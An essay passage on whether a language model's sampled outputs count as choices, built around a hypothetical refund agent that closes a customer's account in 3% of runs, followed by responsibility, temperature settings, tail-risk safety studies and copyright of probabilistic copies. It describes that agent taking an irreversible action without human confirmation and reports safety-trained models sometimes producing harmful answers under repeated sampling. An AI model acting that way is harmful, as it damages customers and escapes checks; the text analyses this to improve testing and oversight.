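### Does the argument hold up?

Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, so a program with the right internal organisation would have beliefs and intentions. Keshet replies that a program could match a person's inputs and outputs without its states meaning anything to it. But functionalists also care about what happens between input and output, and they think that once the causal roles are in place, no question about meaning remains. Keshet assumes, against them, that the states could still lack meaning.

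Many compatibilists say that people act freely when a process that responds to reasons produces their actions. Keshet accepts this standard but thinks language models fail it, because statistical correlations govern what they do. In one sense, the refund agent responds to reasons, since attaching a receipt raises the probability of "refund" from 0.62 to 0.80. Keshet needs a stricter sense, in which the agent also recognises the receipt as a reason and endorses the result. Watching how the agent handles different complaints can't show whether it does this.

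He also notes that a model may write that people ought to keep promises and later justify breaking them. Two reruns of the refund agent can contradict each other in a similar way, but neither has a record of the other, so neither is breaking a commitment. When Shkolnikov's models had a choice written in their context, they kept to it in about 99% of continuations. Contradictions between separate runs are therefore weak evidence about whether a model can keep to a choice within one run.

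Keshet writes that developers use sampling only after training. That is true of pretraining, but reinforcement learning uses sampling during training. He relies on the claim to argue that models learn only patterns in human text, yet reinforcement learning also adjusts the refund agent's odds based on the results of its actions. Correcting the mistake doesn't refute him, because a system can be adjusted after its errors without its outputs meaning anything to it, as when a maker recalibrates a thermometer after every wrong reading.

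His claim that models can't take their acts as their own is also too strong. He says producing an output involves no self-reference, but the experiments with planted words suggest that some models check a word against their earlier internal states before they disown it. This ability is unreliable, and recognising a word as one's own is much less than being answerable for it.

The argument depends little on the sampler. An agent with greedy decoding would fail the same conditions, so the conclusion is broader than the title *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* suggests. If Keshet is right, nobody inside the program makes the choice, however the program selects its tokens.

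### Can a random reply express an intention?

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) do use the random draw as evidence. They argue that words have a definite meaning only if the speaker intends one. If Sita says that a bat is stuck in the window, her intention settles whether she means the animal or the sports equipment. They argue that language models have no such intentions, so their outputs are strictly meaningless.

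Sita's thought has to explain her words, but her intention needn't be explicit. When someone asks her how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she remembers which train goes there, and this belief leads her to answer. She could phrase the answer in many ways, but every version would give the same directions. The tokens a sampler picks from don't share content in this way. Some are fragments of words, and different draws can lead to answers that contradict each other. An engineer influences how often these contradictions occur by setting the temperature.

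The comparison with Sita helps distinguish between the refund agent's draws. Picking "Hi" over "Hello" is like choosing a phrasing, but picking "ask" over "refund" changes what the agent communicates. If an intention to ask explains the reply, the network can't have formed it before the draw, because the same state leads to a refund in other runs. But the network might form an intention later. After the agent writes "The policy covers this", the network's state gives "refund" a probability of 0.98 and largely explains the next word. Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe implicit intentions as connections from internal representations to behaviour, and this state could be one.

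Their point about temperature also doesn't apply to greedy decoding, so the conclusion has to rest on their other arguments. One is that "bat" enters the network as the same list of numbers whichever kind of bat the text is about. This is true, but the network's predictions also depend on the words before "bat", so they can differ between a text about caves and one about cricket.

Some philosophers also deny that a speaker needs much of an intention. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen imagine Lucy, who reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. When she repeats this, she says something false about Peano. She knows nothing else about him, but her use of the name still refers to him because other people use it for him. A model trained on people's texts might borrow the meanings of their words in the same way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that borrowing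 a meaning requires an intention to use the word as others do.

An agent's commands work even if its words mean nothing. When the refund agent writes "refund", the shop's software pays the customer because programmers decided what that command does. If the agent didn't intend the payment, that would count against calling it the agent's choice, but the customer would still be paid.

### The case for the whole system

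List starts from how people explain behaviour. Courts treat a planned crime differently from harm caused while sleepwalking, and he thinks his three conditions for free will capture the difference: agency with goals, alternative actions and causal control.

For the first condition, List adapts Dennett's idea that anything counts as an agent if people can usefully predict it by assuming that it has beliefs and desires. List treats this usefulness as evidence that the agency is real, just as the success of explanations that mention gravity is evidence that gravity exists. He cites research which found that parts of language models reliably encode places and dates. A model trained only to predict tokens may still develop something like beliefs, because an accurate picture of the world helps it predict.

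The refund agent could meet the second condition even if each run is determined. If an engineer starts it with 1,000 different seeds, each seed allows only one action. But a description of the agent's goals and beliefs would be the same for all 1,000 runs, and that description is compatible with all three actions.

List thinks a choice can be predictable. His friends can predict that he will order a non-alcoholic drink, but he still chooses it. Martin Luther reportedly said that he could do no other than stand by his criticism of the Church. List thinks Luther could have given in, but only by abandoning his values. Likewise, a refund agent that is almost certain to give a refund could still be choosing to do so.

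List doesn't discuss the sampler separately, but he attributes free will to the whole AI system, which suggests that the network and the sampler both help to implement the agent. Asking which of them chose would be like asking which part of someone's brain signed a contract, since the network alone doesn't carry out an action and the sampler alone has no goals.

The refund agent still fails the third condition at an even fork, so a draw can belong to the agent even though the agent doesn't control it. List allows that free will may come in degrees, and on his account the refund agent would have less of it at an even fork than at a lopsided one. He doesn't claim that any current system meets all three conditions.

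### Where the two views part

Although Keshet and List reach different conclusions, neither thinks that randomness makes an act free. They could also agree that the refund agent isn't morally responsible, because List thinks responsibility requires a capacity for moral thought as well as free will.

List and Keshet disagree about what a system needs to have a belief or a goal. List thinks observers can establish that it has one by finding the best explanation of what it does, and that the system needn't experience anything. Keshet requires the system's states to mean something to the system itself. He dismisses talk of a machine's beliefs as a tool for prediction. This is a fair reply to Dennett but less fair to List, who treats successful explanation as evidence of something real.

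Each view has a weak point. Keshet allows that meaning of the right kind could have a physical basis, but he doesn't say what evidence would show that a machine had it. List's view requires comparing explanations, and the result may depend on the agent's job. For 1,000 reruns of one complaint, a table of probabilities (62%, 30% and 8%) predicts the outcomes better than any description of the agent's goals. When every complaint is different, a manager who knows that the agent is trying to apply the refund policy can predict much more than such a table can. A language agent that works through long and varied tasks is therefore a better candidate for List's kind of free will than one that sorts complaints into three groups.

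### Who answers for three harmful runs in a hundred?

Suppose the shop's agent can also close customer accounts. Given a certain angry message, the network assigns "reply" a probability of 0.97 and "close" a probability of 0.03. One customer who sends this message loses her account and the warranty records stored in it.

If we blame the agent for this act, we have to judge it more harshly than an identical agent that received the same message and computed the same probabilities, but replied politely because the random number was different. By the difference-making test, the network's state doesn't explain why the agent closed the account rather than replying.

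The 3% tendency is a better target for criticism. It was present in all 100 runs, including the 97 in which nothing went wrong, and further training could reduce it. Criticising it needn't mean blaming the model, though. On Keshet's view, a harmful tendency is a defect, like a thermometer's tendency to read too high. The act still matters for compensation, because the customer who lost her records has a claim that customers in the 97 harmless runs don't.

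Other people helped to determine how often the tendency leads to harm. With the same network, the agent's settings have a large effect:

| Setting | Runs that close the account |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0% |
| Temperature 1, top-p cut of 0.95 | 0% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.1% |
| Temperature 1 | 3% |
| Temperature 2 | 15% |

A developer who raised the temperature from 1 to 2 to make the agent's messages livelier would have made the harm five times as common. That developer chose how much to leave to chance, without ever deciding to close anyone's account. If the shop uses a hosted model with a fixed temperature, the provider made that choice.

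The shop made a different choice when it let the agent close accounts without asking anybody. Hydari and Iqbal advise developers to check an agent's actions before the software carries them out, especially actions that affect money or records. If an employee had to confirm each closure, the 3% would be a nuisance instead of a loss. So the shop is partly responsible even if it had no control over the network or the temperature. Keshet also assigns responsibility to people and institutions, including designers, deployers and users.

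How much blame they deserve depends on what they could have known. A shop that had measured the 3% and launched the agent anyway would deserve more blame than one that had tested it carefully and found nothing.

### What one test run can miss

An agent that does harm in 3% of runs passes a single test 97% of the time. It completes ten runs without harm 74% of the time, and 100 runs about 5% of the time. To have at least a 95% chance of seeing the harm at least once, the shop would need to run that message 99 times. A test with greedy decoding would never reveal the harm, because "close" is never the most probable token.

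Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, call this concealed risk. A request falls into this category if the greedy reply is safe but at least one of several random replies is harmful. If each reply is harmful with probability q, the chance of at least one harmful reply in k tries is:

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

A 1% chance per reply therefore becomes about 15% over 16 replies. Joshi and colleagues also give figures for individual models, but they describe these as simulated, so the figures illustrate the argument but don't test it.

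Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests, such as asking how to write an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. Each model answered every request once with greedy decoding and 10,000 times at a temperature of 1, and another model judged whether the answers were harmful.

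| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A request counts in the last column if even one of 10,000 answers is harmful, so the column doesn't show how often the models give harmful answers. With so many answers per request, a few mistakes by the judging model could also raise the figures. But the gaps are large, and using too few samples can even rank the models in the wrong order. The larger Llama model at first gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after 1,000 samples per request it had done so for more.

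Other studies find that small tests mislead. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) estimates that a single test misclassifies 7.6% of requests. Models switched between refusing and complying at an average rate of 19.4% at temperature 1 and 7.8% at temperature 0, so turning off the random draw didn't make them fully consistent. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), every model had some failures, but estimated failure rates started near zero and levelled off only after a moderate number of samples.

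Running each request ten thousand times takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues developed a shortcut. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then correct for the change by weighting each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Suppose the altered refund agent closes the account in 60% of runs instead of 3%. Each closure then counts as 0.03 / 0.60, or 0.05. If 60 of 100 altered runs end in a closure, the estimate is 60 × 0.05 / 100, or 3%.

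The estimate's typical error is about 0.25 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for 100 ordinary runs. With this method, Angell and colleagues could estimate rates of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. But calculating the weights requires the original model's probabilities, so customers of a hosted model that hides them would have to rely on ordinary runs.

A rate also applies only to the message it was measured on. When Angell and colleagues reworded requests, even without trying to trick the model, the chance of a harmful answer could change by several orders of magnitude. A shop that measured a rate of 3% for one angry message would therefore know little about the rate for the next. *PosteriorBench* (2026) notes that people use a released model far more often, and in more varied ways, than testers did, so behaviour too rare to appear in testing can still occur after release. It proposes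 the task of efficiently finding likely examples of a rare behaviour, which would show developers what the harm looks like as well as how common it is.

Repeated runs are also useful after an incident. Hydari and Iqbal recommend logging an agent's context, settings and tool results so that investigators can replay the run. If the shop reran the angry message 1,000 times and saw about 30 closures, it would know that the agent had a rare tendency and had drawn an unlucky number. If it saw 970, the random draw would hardly matter, and investigators should look at the network's training or the shop's instructions. If it saw none, the replay probably differed from the original run in some important way. An incident report that describes only the failed run can't distinguish these cases, although different people may be responsible in each.

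### Is a rare output already in the model?

Copyright lawyers face a similar problem. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, ask whether a model contains a copy of a book that it reproduces only some of the time. They distinguish the trained model from the decoding procedure, such as greedy decoding or random draws. A Munich court found that ChatGPT contained copies of song lyrics, while an English court found that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy.

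Some cases are fairly clear. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B reproduced nearly all of the first Harry Potter book from a short opening passage, using deterministic decoding. Lemley and Cooper think a court would probably say that this model contains a copy of the book. The same method failed with *Sandman Slim*, a novel also in the training data, so they see no copy of it in the model on current evidence.

A passage that appears once in 1,000 tries is harder to classify. The model hasn't stored the other 999 texts, which suggests that it hasn't stored the passage either. But each of those texts might have had a probability of only 1 in 100 million, so another 1,000 tries might produce the passage again, along with 999 new texts. Lemley and Cooper, who write that "a collection of ingredients is not an end product", tentatively conclude that the model has memorised such a passage in the technical sense,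 but that it probably isn't a copy in the legal sense if extracting it takes thousands of attempts.

The decoding procedure can turn a rare output into a certain one. Suppose a passage has 50 tokens, each the most probable next token with a probability of 0.87. Random sampling produces the whole passage with probability 0.87⁵⁰, or about 0.1%, whereas greedy decoding produces it every time. Greedy decoding would stop the shop's agent from closing accounts, but it could make another harmful reply certain if each of that reply's tokens ranked first.

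The legal threshold for a copy doesn't apply to harm. Under copyright law, whether a model contains a copy of a work depends on whether the work exists in it in a stable form, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing the work may be too small for that. But an agent with the same chance of closing a customer's account over a complaint would close about 100 accounts in 100,000 similar complaints, and a shop could foresee that.

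The distinction between model and decoding procedure carries over better, because it affects who is responsible. Lemley and Cooper explain that if a model contains a copy of a book, anyone who copies the model's weights also copies the book, even if the model never outputs any of it, but if the copy exists only once the model generates it, publishing the weights doesn't copy the book. Similarly, a company that publishes the weights of the shop's model passes on the tendency to close accounts, but whoever runs the model chooses the temperature and decides whether the "close" command works.
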